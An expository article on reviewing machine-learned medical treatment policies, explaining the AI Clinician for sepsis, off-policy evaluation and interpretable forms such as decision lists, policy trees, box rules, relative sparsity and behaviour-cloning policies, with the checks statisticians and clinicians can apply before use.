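# Clinical review of machine-learned treatment policies with interpretable rules

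## Learned treatment policies and the two kinds of clinical review

A treatment policy is a rule that assigns a treatment to each patient based on the patient's recorded facts. Some policies fit in a sentence, such as one that the statisticians Gail and Simon drew from breast cancer trial data in 1985: if the patient is 50 or younger and her progesterone receptor level is at most 10, give chemotherapy alone; otherwise give chemotherapy with tamoxifen (quoted by Zhang, Laber and colleagues, 2015, in *Using Decision Lists to Construct Interpretable and Parsimonious Treatment Regimes*). Algorithms now derive much larger policies from hospital records, with hundreds of patient types and dozens of dose combinations, which no doctor can take in at a glance. One proposed remedy is to make the algorithm express its policy as a short rule, so that a clinical team can review it before any patient receives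 treatment under it. Whether this works depends on how such policies are learned and what the team is supposed to catch.

### From hospital records to a policy

Low blood pressure in intensive care is a common example in this research. Organs need blood at sufficient pressure, and Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, treat a mean arterial pressure below 65 mm Hg as pathological. Doctors raise blood pressure mainly by giving fluids into a vein or by giving vasopressors, drugs that constrict the blood vessels. Traditionally, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, they give fluids first, usually at least 30 mL per kilogram of body weight, and then vasopressors if the patient remains in shock. Too much fluid can collect in the tissues and damage organs, and doctors still disagree about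 the right balance. Hospital records therefore contain many similar patients who received different treatments, and an algorithm can compare their outcomes.

Before learning starts, researchers must define the states, treatments and reward. A state summarizes the patient at one moment, using information such as blood pressure, heart rate, laboratory results and doses so far. The treatments are the options available at that moment, which might be as few as four (nothing, fluids, vasopressors, or both drugs and fluids). The reward is a number that scores the result, so it sets the goal. Researchers might score the patient's blood pressure a few hours later or whether the patient is alive three months later, and the two choices can produce different policies from the same records.

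A policy maps each state to a treatment, or to probabilities over treatments. In the example in *Relative Sparsity for Medical Decision Problems* (Weisenthal, Thurston and Ertefaie, 2022), the policy takes blood pressure and heart rate and returns the probability of giving a vasopressor. Current practice, meaning what clinicians did in the records, is also a policy, because in a given state some share of patients got each treatment. Its technical name is the behaviour policy. Most work on learned policies for intensive care uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods for choosing a sequence of actions when the result may arrive only at the end.

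The number that the algorithm tries to maximise is the policy value, the average reward to expect if clinicians treated every patient as the policy prescribes. Nobody can ethically find that out by trying an unproven policy on patients, so researchers estimate it from the records of patients under current practice. This is off-policy evaluation. For a single decision, one standard estimate is

V(π) = (1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ | sᵢ) / b(aᵢ | sᵢ)] × Rᵢ

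where patient i was in state sᵢ, received treatment aᵢ and had reward Rᵢ, while π and b are the probabilities of that treatment under the new policy and under current practice. Suppose that clinicians gave a vasopressor to a quarter of the patients in some state, and that the new policy gives it to all of them. Each patient who got the drug then counts four times (1 divided by 0.25), and the remaining three quarters count for nothing. The estimate is only as good as its assumptions. One of them is that the records include every factor that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome, and Zhang and colleagues point out that this is untestable outside a randomised study.

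### The AI Clinician

The standard example in the field is the AI Clinician, a system for treating sepsis, in which the body's disordered response to an infection damages its own organs. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built it from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour blocks and described each block by 48 variables, including age, vital signs, laboratory values and the treatment so far. A clustering algorithm then sorted the blocks into 750 groups with similar measurements, each of which is one state.

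The treatments were the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in a block. Each could be zero or fall into one of four bands, giving 5 × 5 = 25 combinations. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards. A fall in blood pressure on the second day therefore affected the expected reward only if it changed the patient's chance of survival.

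The researchers used the records to count how often patients in each state, on each dose combination, moved to each of the other states in the next four hours. As a safeguard, they left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. They then used policy iteration to compute the treatment policy. This procedure starts from an arbitrary policy, calculates the expected final reward from every state, switches each state to the dose with the best expected result, and repeats until nothing changes.

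The output is a table of 750 rows, each with one recommended dose combination. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. In a second database of 79,073 admissions, patients received vasopressors 17% of the time and would have received them 30% of the time under the policy. The researchers estimated the policy's value at 84.5 on the scale from −100 to +100, against 56.9 for current practice. Most relevant here, they also described its recommendations as "clinically interpretable".

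The system was a proof of concept. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) wrote that it was nowhere near ready to direct drug doses. The field has not moved far past that stage. Zhao's (2026) review, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, describes the field as "rich in policies but poor in intervention evidence".

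### Why nobody can check it by reading the table

The policy's 750 rows are open to inspection, and the researchers published their code. Someone with enough time could even apply the policy by hand, by finding the cluster centre closest to the patient and looking up the dose for that cluster.

The policy is hard for clinicians to check. Jeter and colleagues illustrate the design with a patient in "state 517" whom clinicians usually treat with "action 8". State 517 has no clinical name. It is a set of 48 averages over four-hour blocks that were grouped together, and a doctor must picture a patient from those averages before judging the dose. Reviewing the whole policy means doing this for all 750 states, which have 36,000 averages between them. At two minutes a state, that would take 25 hours, which a committee might be willing to spend. But the committee still could not see why any state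 has the dose it has, because the best dose depends on which states it tends to lead to and what the policy does in them. The reasons are in a grid of 750 × 750 × 25 transition probabilities, a little over 14 million in total.

The rows also vary between runs of the program, at least in a cruder version of the same problem. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) learned a sepsis policy from 100 clusters, then reran the clustering four times on the same data from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original one on treatment only 26% of the time. If the AI Clinician's rows vary similarly, a committee's approval would apply only to the run it reviewed.

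### Readable rules and explained black boxes

An interpretable policy is one whose complete decision rule a person can read and apply by hand. Zhang and colleagues give an example for chronic depression, estimated from trial data. Patients who score above 1 for bodily anxiety and above 2 for slowed movement and thought receive the drug nefazodone. Of the remaining patients, those who score above 23 for general anxiety and above 2 for sleep disturbance receive psychotherapy. All others receive both treatments. A psychiatrist can dispute any step of this rule, including a specific threshold such as the 23 for general anxiety.

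The alternative is to keep the opaque policy and fit a second model to explain it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such explanations must be wrong somewhere, since an explanation that matched the original model everywhere could replace it. If the explanation agrees with the original in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are.

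The claim that the AI Clinician is interpretable was of this second sort. Komorowski and colleagues trained further models to predict, from the patient's variables, whether doctors gave a drug and whether the policy would give it, and then ranked the variables by importance. Jeter and colleagues objected that the ranking reveals nothing about any single dose. They imagined a policy that copies the doctors for most patients but withdraws treatment from those who score high for other illnesses. The ranking would identify the factors behind that score but would not explain the rationale for treatment. Komorowski and colleagues answered that the ranking was meant to show which variables drive a decision, whichever way the decision goes, and conceded that it does not make the policy interpretable for an individual patient. This is a serious limitation for reviewers, who need to know which way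 the decision goes.

Later explanations are more detailed but still incomplete. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the AI Clinician and trained a classifier for each of the 750 states to show which measurements put a patient in that state. This explains how patients are grouped, but still not why a group gets its particular dose. *Locally Interpretable Individualized Treatment Rules for Black-Box Decision Models* (2026) instead fits a small readable model around each patient, in one application to 454 patients for whom the choice was between tamoxifen and an alternative drug. Its argument is that a single readable rule would hide real differences between patients, which may well be true. However, this leaves a review committee with a separate model for every patient and no rule to read as a whole.

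### Before use and at the bedside

"Clinical review" can mean two different tasks. In pre-use review, a clinical team examines the whole policy before it affects any patient. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) designed a policy for treating low blood pressure with this kind of review in mind, in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*. It has 19 patient groups and four treatment options, few enough to display in one figure. In bedside review, a clinician accepts, changes or rejects one recommendation for one patient. Sivaraman and colleagues simulated this setting with 24 intensive care clinicians.

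A clinician at the bedside can examine the patient. A doctor unsure about giving more fluid, for example, can raise the patient's legs and watch the response, or use ultrasound, and the policy has access to neither result. But this clinician sees one recommendation at a time, often in a hurry, and cannot easily tell whether an odd one is isolated or part of a pattern. The team reviewing the policy before use can look for such patterns but cannot examine the patient. Zhao notes that clinicians who accept some advice, alter some and ignore the rest create a joint policy of human and machine, so the estimated value of the machine's policy alone is not the value that patients would get.

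Reviewers are meant to find several kinds of fault, and some are easier to find in one kind of review than in the other. Coding errors are a matter for pre-use review. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician and found faults in the data preparation. A doctor at the bedside would have seen only the strange doses that resulted.

Doctors can spot implausible advice whether it appears in a rule or on a screen. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned sepsis policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the very sickest patients, which an intensive care doctor should object to. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment as better even though it had almost never been tried.

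The two reviews can complement each other when variables are missing from the data. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026), a study of hepatitis C treatment in patients who also have HIV, warns that contraindications every physician knows are likely to be absent from the data, so an "optimal" rule may leave patients worse off than current practice does. A team reviewing the rule before use can ask what it leaves out, and the bedside clinician can check the patient for the contraindication. Missing treatments cause a similar problem. When Gottesman and colleagues let an algorithm decide only about intubation, it chose intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did, because it had no other way to help a patient who was getting worse. The excess disappeared once they added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

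A wrong goal is harder to see, because a recommended dose doesn't show the reward function behind it. Jeter and colleagues faulted the AI Clinician for scoring only survival and ignoring blood pressure during treatment. Komorowski and colleagues replied that treatments which improve short-term numbers have sometimes worsened survival, and that survival is what matters to patients. Both positions are medically reasonable. A team that can examine the reward function should consider this dispute, since a doctor judging a single recommendation at three in the morning is unlikely even to notice it.

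Harm to a subgroup, the last fault on the list, is probably the hardest to catch at the bedside. A good average can hide worse results for a minority of patients, and a clinician who treats patients one by one may never see enough of that minority to notice. The pre-use team can check for this harm if it has results broken down by group, which the rule alone does not contain.

### The claim in three premises

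The case for writing a policy as a short rule comes down to this:

1. People can read a short rule.
2. People who read it will notice its errors.
3. Once they have noticed an error, they can correct it before it harms anyone.

If all three hold, a clinical team can properly check a readable policy before using it. But each needs its own evidence, and showing that one holds does little to establish the others.

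The first premise is mostly about the rule, and researchers can test it by counting conditions or by asking a clinician to apply the rule by hand. The 19 groups of Zhang and colleagues are easy to look through, but assigning a patient to one requires computing a measure of similarity over 123 variables. The second premise is about people, and the direct test is to show reviewers advice with known faults and count how many they catch. Whether the third premise holds depends on the fault. A programmer can fix a coding error quickly. If the team moves a threshold because it looks wrong, it has a new policy, and someone must estimate that policy's value from the same records. If the hospital never recorded a variable, the team can restrict the rule or abandon it, but can't add the variable by rewording the rule.

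## Making a policy short enough to read

An algorithm that can choose any policy will usually choose a complicated one, because each extra distinction between patients can raise the estimated value a little. To get a short policy, researchers fix a form in advance, such as a list of if-then clauses, and have the algorithm look for the policy of that form with the highest estimated value. Most forms limit the policy's length. Others limit how far the policy departs from current practice, which may suit a team that already knows that practice well.

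### If-then lists

A decision list is a series of if-then clauses, read from the top until one fits the patient. The breast cancer and depression rules quoted earlier are both decision lists. Zhang and colleagues allow each clause one or two variables, compare each variable with a threshold, and join two comparisons with "and" or "or". They exclude weighted sums. An earlier analysis of the breast cancer trial had produced one, which gave chemotherapy alone if age plus 7.98 times the logarithm of (1 + receptor level) was 60 or less. Doctors could use that rule, but few could judge whether 60 is the right cutoff.

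The program builds the list one clause at a time. It tries every permitted condition with every pair of treatments and keeps the one-clause list with the highest estimated value. It then fixes that clause, searches for the best second one, and so on. "If A, drug 1; otherwise drug 2" gives the same advice as "if not A, drug 2; otherwise drug 1", but the next clause would divide the patients without A in the first version and those with A in the second, so the program tries both. It stops when the best new clause improves the estimated value by less than about 1.64 standard errors, or when the list reaches ten clauses, which no list did in the tests. Researchers can also bar clauses that cover too few patients.

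A list can reduce the number of tests a patient needs. In the depression rule, a patient who meets the first clause never needs the anxiety and sleep scores in the second. Different lists can lead to the same treatments while requiring different measurements, so the program picks the list that requires the fewest measurements per patient on average. Reviewers also need to consider the order of the clauses. The threshold of 23 for general anxiety applies only to patients who did not meet the first clause, so a psychiatrist who judges the second clause by itself has the wrong patients in mind.

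### Policy trees and the doubly robust score

A policy tree is a set of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. Every path ends in a leaf, which specifies a treatment. In a tree of depth 2, each patient's path has at most two questions, and the whole tree has at most three questions and four leaves. Each further level can double the number of leaves.

To choose the questions, the program needs to know how each patient would have done on each treatment, but the records show only the treatment that the patient received. A common solution is the doubly robust score, which Tschernutter, Hatt and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Learning via Hyperbox Search*, use to fit the policy trees that they compare with their own method. For patient i and treatment a, it is

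score(i, a) = m(i, a) + Dᵢₐ × [Yᵢ − m(i, a)] / e(i, a)

Here m(i, a) is the outcome that a statistical model predicts for patient i under treatment a, and Yᵢ is the observed outcome. Dᵢₐ is 1 if the patient received a and 0 if not, and e(i, a) is the estimated probability that a patient like this one receives a. The score is the prediction, plus a correction for patients who received a, because the prediction can be checked only against their outcomes.

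Suppose the model predicts that a patient given a certain drug has a 0.70 probability of survival, and that similar patients receive the drug with probability 0.4. If this patient received the drug and survived, the outcome is 1, the prediction error is 1 - 0.70 = 0.30, and the score is 0.70 + 0.30/0.4 = 1.45.

The score can be as high as 1.45 because it only has to be right on average and isn't a forecast of this patient's chance of survival. If the patient had died on the drug, the score would have been 0.70 − 0.70/0.4 = −1.05, and if the patient had not received the drug, it would have been 0.70. Suppose that 40 of 100 such patients receive the drug and that the true survival rate on it is 70%. The 28 treated patients who survive contribute 40.6, the 12 who die contribute −12.6 and the 60 untreated patients contribute 42. The total is 70, so the average is 0.70, which matches the true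 survival rate.

The average score can still be correct when the model's prediction is wrong. Suppose the model predicts 0.70 but only half of the treated patients survive. Then 20 patients score 1.45, another 20 score −1.05 and 60 score 0.70, so the average is 0.50, the true rate. Cutting the scores off at 0 and 1 would give 0.62. The average is also correct if the prediction of 0.70 is right but the program wrongly puts the treatment probability at 0.2, because the errors for survivors and non-survivors both double and still cancel. The score is called doubly robust because either of the two models may be wrong, but there is no such guarantee if both are. Small treatment probabilities are also a problem. A survivor who had a 2% chance of receiving the drug would score 15.7 and could decide the treatment for a whole leaf.

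The program estimates the value of any tree by averaging these scores over patients, using each patient's score for the treatment that the tree assigns. It gives each leaf the treatment with the highest average score there, and looks for questions that make the overall average as high as possible. Zhang and colleagues estimate the value of their lists with the same score.

Tree programs commonly add one question at a time, which can fail when variables matter only in combination. If a drug helps young men and older women and harms everyone else, splitting on either age or sex alone gains nothing, so the program may not split at all. In one simulation by Tschernutter and colleagues, the best treatment depended on four variables jointly, and both trees and decision lists did only slightly better than a simple weighted sum. They also tried a program that optimises the whole tree at once, but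 it fitted the noise in the data, and deeper trees did not help.

### Rules made of boxes

Tschernutter and colleagues' method builds a rule from boxes. A box is a set of ranges, such as age 20 to 60 and weight 50 to 80 kg. A patient who falls inside at least one box gets the treatment, and everyone else gets the alternative.

The program needs to consider only the smallest box around each subset of patients, but n patients have about 2ⁿ subsets, which is too many to list even for a hundred patients. So it starts with a few boxes and finds the best combination of them. It then solves a separate problem to find a new box that would improve the result, adds it, and repeats until no such box exists. Even so, the method is practical only for about 1,000 patients and fewer than 15 variables.

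The clinical team can cap the number of boxes or decide how much benefit it would give up for a simpler policy. In an HIV example, where the outcome is the rise in CD4 cells (the immune cells that the virus destroys), a team might accept an average rise that is smaller by 25 cells per cubic millimetre for each box removed.

That example used 12 variables from 1,056 patients in a randomised trial to choose between the drug zidovudine alone and zidovudine with zalcitabine. The program returned five boxes with 28 conditions in total. The first box covers ages 13 to 62, weights from 47.8 to 87.09 kg (the upper limit is the weight of a trial patient), CD4 counts from 122 to 411, CD8 counts (another type of immune cell) from 116 to 2,130, and a score of at least 90 out of 100 on a scale of daily functioning.

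A reader can follow the boxes by hand and find an odd gap between them. For example, a 35-year-old who weighs 70 kg, with a perfect functioning score and a CD8 count of 800, gets both drugs at a CD4 count of 410, zidovudine alone at 430, and both drugs again at 460. There is no obvious medical reason for this gap, which probably reflects where the trial's patients happened to fall. Each box looks reasonable by itself, so the reader has to compare them to see the gap.

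Ten practitioners, most of them doctors, rated this policy for interpretability. Nine gave it more than 5 out of 10, and nine would consider using its recommendations. Overall they slightly preferred the decision tree. But the questionnaire described the box method as "new" and the competing methods as having no theoretical guarantees of accuracy, which may have biased the answers. The practitioners also rated only how interpretable the rule seemed and didn't have to find a fault in it.

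### Relative sparsity

Weisenthal and colleagues leave the rule at its full length and shorten the list of changes. In their policy, the probability of giving a vasopressor depends on a weighted sum of the patient's measurements. They first estimate the weights b that describe current practice. Then they choose new weights β to maximise

V(β) − λ Σₖ |βₖ − bₖ|

where V is the estimated policy value and the sum runs over the measurements. The number λ sets the price of departing from current practice. Moving one weight by a small amount d costs λ × d, so the weight moves only if the estimated value rises by more than that. Otherwise it stays exactly where current practice has it. At a high enough λ nothing changes, and as λ falls, the weights with most to gain break away.

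The team can choose λ by setting the lowest value that would justify a change and the number of weights it is willing to change, then taking the largest λ that meets both. Weisenthal and colleagues suggest that many changes may be acceptable in a primary care clinic, where a doctor can watch a mild blood pressure drug work over time, but they would want very few in intensive care.

Their own example comes from intensive care. It uses nine measurements for each of about 4,700 patients whose mean arterial pressure had fallen below 60. The decision was whether to give a vasopressor between 15 and 30 minutes after the fall, and the reward was the blood pressure at 30 minutes. They asked for a policy that changed one weight and had a value at least two standard errors above current practice. The resulting policy changed the weight for blood pressure, and the estimated average pressure at 30 minutes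 rose from 57.46 to 59.89.

A doctor can review this change in a minute, and should probably object to it. In current practice, patients with lower blood pressure are more likely to get the drug. In the new policy, the weight for blood pressure is slightly positive but close to zero, so how low the pressure is barely affects the decision. Without the penalty, the best-scoring policy would recommend the drug for everyone, most strongly for patients with higher pressure. Weisenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the data may be missing something, or that a reward based only on blood pressure may be too simple, and say the medical team should review any policy the method produces. The example is a good argument for the method because the team only has to discuss the strange part of the policy.

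The choice of which weight to change is uncertain. Across 500 simulated datasets, the method picked the most important variable 97% of the time, but it also picked each of seven irrelevant variables 10% to 12% of the time. The original method gives no sound way to test whether a changed weight differs from the old one, and the confidence intervals in the original paper only illustrate the uncertainty. The policy with the highest value treats each patient with a probability of 0 or 1, which a weighted sum of this kind can produce only with infinite weights. *Inference for relative sparsity* (Weisenthal, Thurston and Ertefaie, 2026) adds a second penalty that pulls the treatment probabilities towards current practice and keeps the weights finite. It uses half of the patients to decide which weights change and the other half to estimate them with valid confidence intervals, so a team can see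 whether a changed weight is distinguishable from the one it replaces. The newer method also handles a series of decisions.

### Keeping the commonest treatments

Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, a paper that appeared in conference proceedings in 2026, start from what most clinicians already do. They fit a tree that predicts the clinicians' treatment choices, so each leaf holds patients whom clinicians treated in similar ways. Their policy then keeps only the k commonest treatments in each leaf:

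π(a | s) = b(a | s) / Zₖ if a is among the k commonest treatments in state s, and 0 otherwise

Here b(a | s) is the probability of treatment a under current practice, and Zₖ is the sum of these probabilities over the k most common treatments. Dividing by Zₖ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that clinicians in some leaf gave drug A to 50% of patients, B to 30%, C to 15% and D to 5%. With k = 1, the policy always gives A. With k = 2, it gives A with probability 0.50/0.80 = 62.5% and B with probability 37.5%. With k = 4, it is the same as current practice. A second version also uses outcomes. From the k most common treatments, it picks the one whose recipients in that leaf did best on average.

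For chronic diseases a single tree works poorly, because patients usually stay on the drug they have. The tree splits on the previous drug first and then repeats much the same splits under each drug. Matsson and colleagues therefore fit one tree to predict whether the patient changes treatment, and another, using only the visits where treatment changed, to predict the new one. If the first tree gives a 20% chance of a change, the current drug gets a probability of 80%, and the other drugs share the remaining 20% in proportion to their probabilities in the second tree. A third tree handles the first visit. Reviewers should know that with k = 1, the policy continues the current drug whenever the chance of a change is below 50%, even if that chance is 45% and the patient is doing badly.

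They tested the method on two groups of patients. The first was 1,565 people with rheumatoid arthritis from a US registry, who were starting their first biologic or targeted drug and had at least two years of follow-up. They had eight treatment options, and the reward was 10 minus the disease activity score at the next visit. A disease activity score of 10 separates low from moderate activity. The second group was 11,482 sepsis patients from the Boston hospital's records. This test used the AI Clinician's 25 dose combinations and its reward of +100 or −100, but only the first 24 hours of data.

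The readable trees predicted clinicians' choices about as well as a neural network did. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the three-tree model scored 94.9 for arthritis, compared with 92.0 for a single tree and 91.8 for the network. For sepsis, the three-tree model scored 86.8 and the network 88.1. Splitting up the decision did not help for sepsis because clinicians give fluids and vasopressors continuously, so there is no natural moment of switching.

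Matsson and colleagues then compared the estimated values with those of four offline reinforcement learning methods, which learn from stored records without trying treatments on new patients. The figures are averages over 50 random splits of the data, and higher is better.

| Policy | Arthritis | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | −1.1 | 71.6 |
| Commonest treatment (k = 1) | 0.7 | 74.1 |
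| Two commonest (k = 2) | 0.0 | 74.6 |
| Three commonest (k = 3) | −0.5 | 75.1 |
| Best outcome among two commonest | 1.2 | 80.7 |
| Best outcome among three commonest | 3.2 | 85.3 |
| Q-learning | 0.0 | 86.0 |
| Deep Q-learning | 0.0 | 89.3 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −1.8 | 83.0 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −0.9 | 67.3 |
| Random treatment | 1.7 | 97.9 |

High scores mean very little in sepsis, because random treatment scores highest of all. Three of the four reinforcement learning methods also score well above the policies that keep only the one, two or three most common treatments. The reinforcement learning estimates for sepsis rest on the equivalent of 2 to 19 patients, compared with 64 for the most-common-treatment policy. In arthritis, they rest on the equivalent of 3 to 7 patients, compared with 406.

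The arthritis result for k = 1 is the most convincing. The middle half of its estimates ran from 0.4 to 0.8, compared with −1.2 to −1.0 for current practice, a difference of about 1.8 points of disease activity per visit. Some of that difference may not be real, because doctors tend to continue a drug that is working. If the trees miss some of the signs that it is working, choosing the usual treatment will look better than it is. The sepsis gain is small, and the estimates for k = 1 vary enough to include no gain.

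A separate switching tree also lets researchers raise the probability of switching treatment by a fixed amount and estimate the effect. In arthritis, more switching lowered the estimated disease activity in most cases, though the estimates became much less certain. Matsson and colleagues recommend checking, leaf by leaf, whether the altered probabilities make clinical sense for the patients in that leaf, which is manageable when there are few leaves.

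### What the reviewer reads

The forms differ a good deal in how many items a team has to check. The AI Clinician's table is included for scale.

| Policy | Items to check |
|---|---|
| AI Clinician | 36,000 averages, 750 dose combinations |
| Decision list for depression | 4 thresholds, 3 treatments |
| Policy tree of depth 2 | at most 3 questions, 4 treatments |
| Five boxes for HIV | 28 conditions (25 of them ranges with two limits), 6 treatment entries |
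| Vasopressor policy with relative sparsity | 1 changed weight, 8 unchanged |
| Two commonest treatments, tree of depth 2 | at most 3 questions, 8 treatments with probabilities |

These counts measure the work of review only roughly. The eight unchanged weights in the vasopressor policy take no time to review if the team trusts current practice, but a team that doubts it has to read all nine weights. The depth-2 tree in the last row is also smaller than Matsson and colleagues allowed. Their trees could be up to nine levels deep with as little as 1% of the data in a leaf, which permits up to 100 leaves.

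All of these forms omit information, starting with how the variables were made. "Blood pressure" in the vasopressor policy is the latest reading in a 15-minute window, and where a measurement was missing, the program carried the previous one forward. In the arthritis data, only 278 of the 1,565 patients had a result for one diagnostic antibody test at their first visit, and the program filled such gaps with the most common result. If a tree split on that antibody result, most patients would go down one branch because of a filled-in value, and a reader couldn't tell this from the tree.

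A short rule also groups different patients together. The last clause of the depression list assigns combined treatment to all remaining patients, regardless of why the earlier clauses didn't apply to them. The vasopressor policy has no variable for the cause of low blood pressure, so it recommends the same treatment for a patient who is bleeding and one with sepsis if their nine measurements match. With a tree, the team can at least ask for a description of the patients in each leaf, including variables the tree doesn't use.

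Shortening a policy can also remove detail about treatments. The vasopressor policy covers only whether to give a drug, not which of five drugs or how much. The arthritis policies choose among drug classes, so one may recommend a TNF inhibitor (a drug that blocks an inflammatory protein) without specifying which one. Often it is sensible to leave these choices to the doctor. But a team that approves a rule for when to give a vasopressor has not approved a dose, which the software developers will need.

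Clinicians can help most at this stage, before any fitting starts. In *Learning Explainable Treatment Policies with Clinician-Informed Representations*, Ferstad, Fox and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of policy for remote monitoring of young people with type 1 diabetes. One kind used patient descriptions and actions designed with clinical knowledge, and the other used black-box versions of both. The clinician-informed policies were significantly more effective and more efficient, so the variables that people could understand also worked better for the algorithm in that setting. The study covers one programme for one disease, but it suggests that clinicians who see only the finished rule are brought in too late.

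### What simplicity costs

Using a short list worsens the estimated outcome hardly at all in one example and noticeably in another. For breast cancer, an estimated 65% of patients had three years of disease-free survival under Zhang and colleagues' list, compared with 66% under a regression on all five variables. For depression, the list uses four of the 50 available variables and the regression uses 24. The estimated average depression score, where lower is better, was 12.9 under the list and 11.8 under the regression. Zhang and colleagues still regard the list as high in quality, but a psychiatrist might think a difference of 1.1 points is too large, and could reasonably ask for a somewhat longer list before settling on this one.

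In their simulations, a short list could do better than a regression if its form matched the way patients respond. When the best possible policy was a short list, the fitted list had a value of 2.78 and the regression 2.53. When the best policy was a weighted sum of four variables, the list reached only 2.89, against 3.37 for the regression. With real patients, nobody knows beforehand which form fits, but researchers can also fit a flexible policy and show the team the difference in estimated value.

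In the HIV data, the simple form did not appear to worsen performance. The five boxes scored −0.0540 on a scale where lower is better, a tree −0.0349 and a neural network −0.0340. This is weak evidence, because the box program minimises this same score and the figures have no margins of error. Tschernutter and colleagues' simulation with the four joint variables is more informative, because the true best policy was known. With enough boxes, the method did about as well as the neural network. The number of boxes needed can make the policy long to read, though, and a decision tree equivalent to five boxes over 12 variables could be 120 levels deep in the worst case.

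### Is a short rule too crude for individual patients?

Many doctors will feel that four thresholds leave out too much about a patient. They have a point, and the gap of 1.1 points in the depression trial may be part of that loss. But a policy that draws finer distinctions bases each one on fewer patients, so some of those distinctions will be noise, as with the whole-tree program that gained nothing from deeper trees.

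A rule need not pick a single treatment. It can rule out the poor treatments, offer two or three that are about equally good, and leave the choice to the clinician, who can see the patient and knows things the hospital never recorded. Matsson and colleagues' policies work this way when k, the number of treatments offered, is 2 or more. The policy's probabilities can help the clinician choose.

The method selects treatments by how often clinicians used them, but a common treatment can be clearly worse than the alternative. In the arthritis data, the policy's estimated value fell from 0.7 to 0.0 and then to −0.5 as the number of options went from one to three. In the sepsis data, it barely changed. Before a policy can present its options as nearly equivalent, someone has to estimate the outcome of each option in each leaf and decide how small a difference can be ignored. More options also mean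 more reviewing, because the team must be satisfied that every treatment offered is acceptable for every kind of patient in the leaf.

Offering a choice also results in the joint policy of clinician and machine that Zhao describes. For k = 2 in the earlier example, the value estimate assumes that 62.5% of patients get drug A and 37.5% get drug B. Clinicians who choose based on the patient in front of them will not follow those proportions, so the results could be better or worse than the estimate.

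## Checking data support and estimated benefit

Statisticians should finish their checks before any clinician reviews the rule, because a committee could otherwise spend an afternoon debating a threshold based on a dozen patients. Statisticians can find such problems in the records. Most of the checks assess how much evidence supports each recommendation, or whether the estimated benefit would hold with different patients.

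### Patients per leaf and treatment

The simplest check is to count how many patients in each leaf received each treatment, because even a large leaf can have too few patients on one treatment to estimate its effect. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared three drug strategies and included 342 patients with chronic liver disease. Only 27 of them had received epinephrine, so the study did not estimate epinephrine's effect in that group.

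Tree programs usually let researchers set a minimum number of patients per leaf, but this does not guarantee a minimum number per treatment. In this study, the minimum leaf size was 5% of the sample, or about 121 patients. If 14% of them had received epinephrine, the same share as in the whole study, the estimate for epinephrine in that leaf would be based on 17 patients.

The researchers also excluded 620 of 3,035 patients because at least one strategy had an estimated probability below 1% or above 99% for them. This is sensible, since the records offer hardly any basis for comparing strategies in such patients. But about one in five patients at a hospital using the rule would still be like this, so reviewers need a description of these patients and a clear statement that the rule does not cover them.

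### How a series of decisions uses up the data

The ratio π/b that weights each patient's outcome in off-policy evaluation is the importance weight. When a patient's course involves several decisions, the estimate multiplies the ratios together:

wᵢ = Πₜ π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ) / b(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)

Here t runs over the decisions for patient i. A fixed rule allows only one treatment in each state, so if the treatment given differs from the rule even once, the whole product is zero and that patient's outcome doesn't count toward the estimate.

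Suppose that clinicians happen to agree with a fixed rule 80% of the time, independently at each decision. Out of 1,000 patients, the number whose whole course matches the rule falls quickly:

| Decisions per patient | Courses that match throughout | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 328 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 107 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 12 | 87 |

With 12 patients, one more death would raise the estimated mortality by about 8 percentage points. Even 90% agreement would leave only about 122 patients after 20 decisions. A rule for a single decision avoids this compounding loss of patients, which is a good reason to prefer one where it is clinically appropriate.

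Real treatment decisions are not independent, and the patients whose care matches a policy throughout tend to be unusual. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned sepsis policies matched the full course of treatment for an average of only 25 of 3,855 test patients. These patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour blocks, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy of always giving the clinicians' most common dose combination matched only 167 patients. Under one standard estimator, the best policy appeared to be never giving fluids or vasopressors, because the only patients who matched that policy were those well enough to go without both.

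### Effective sample size

Counting the patients with non-zero weights is still too generous if a few of them carry most of the weight. The effective sample size corrects for this:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If 100 patients have equal weights, the effective sample size is 100. If 99 of them have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 101, that one patient has about half of the total weight. The weights sum to 200 and their squares sum to 10,300, so the effective sample size is 200² / 10,300, or about 3.9.

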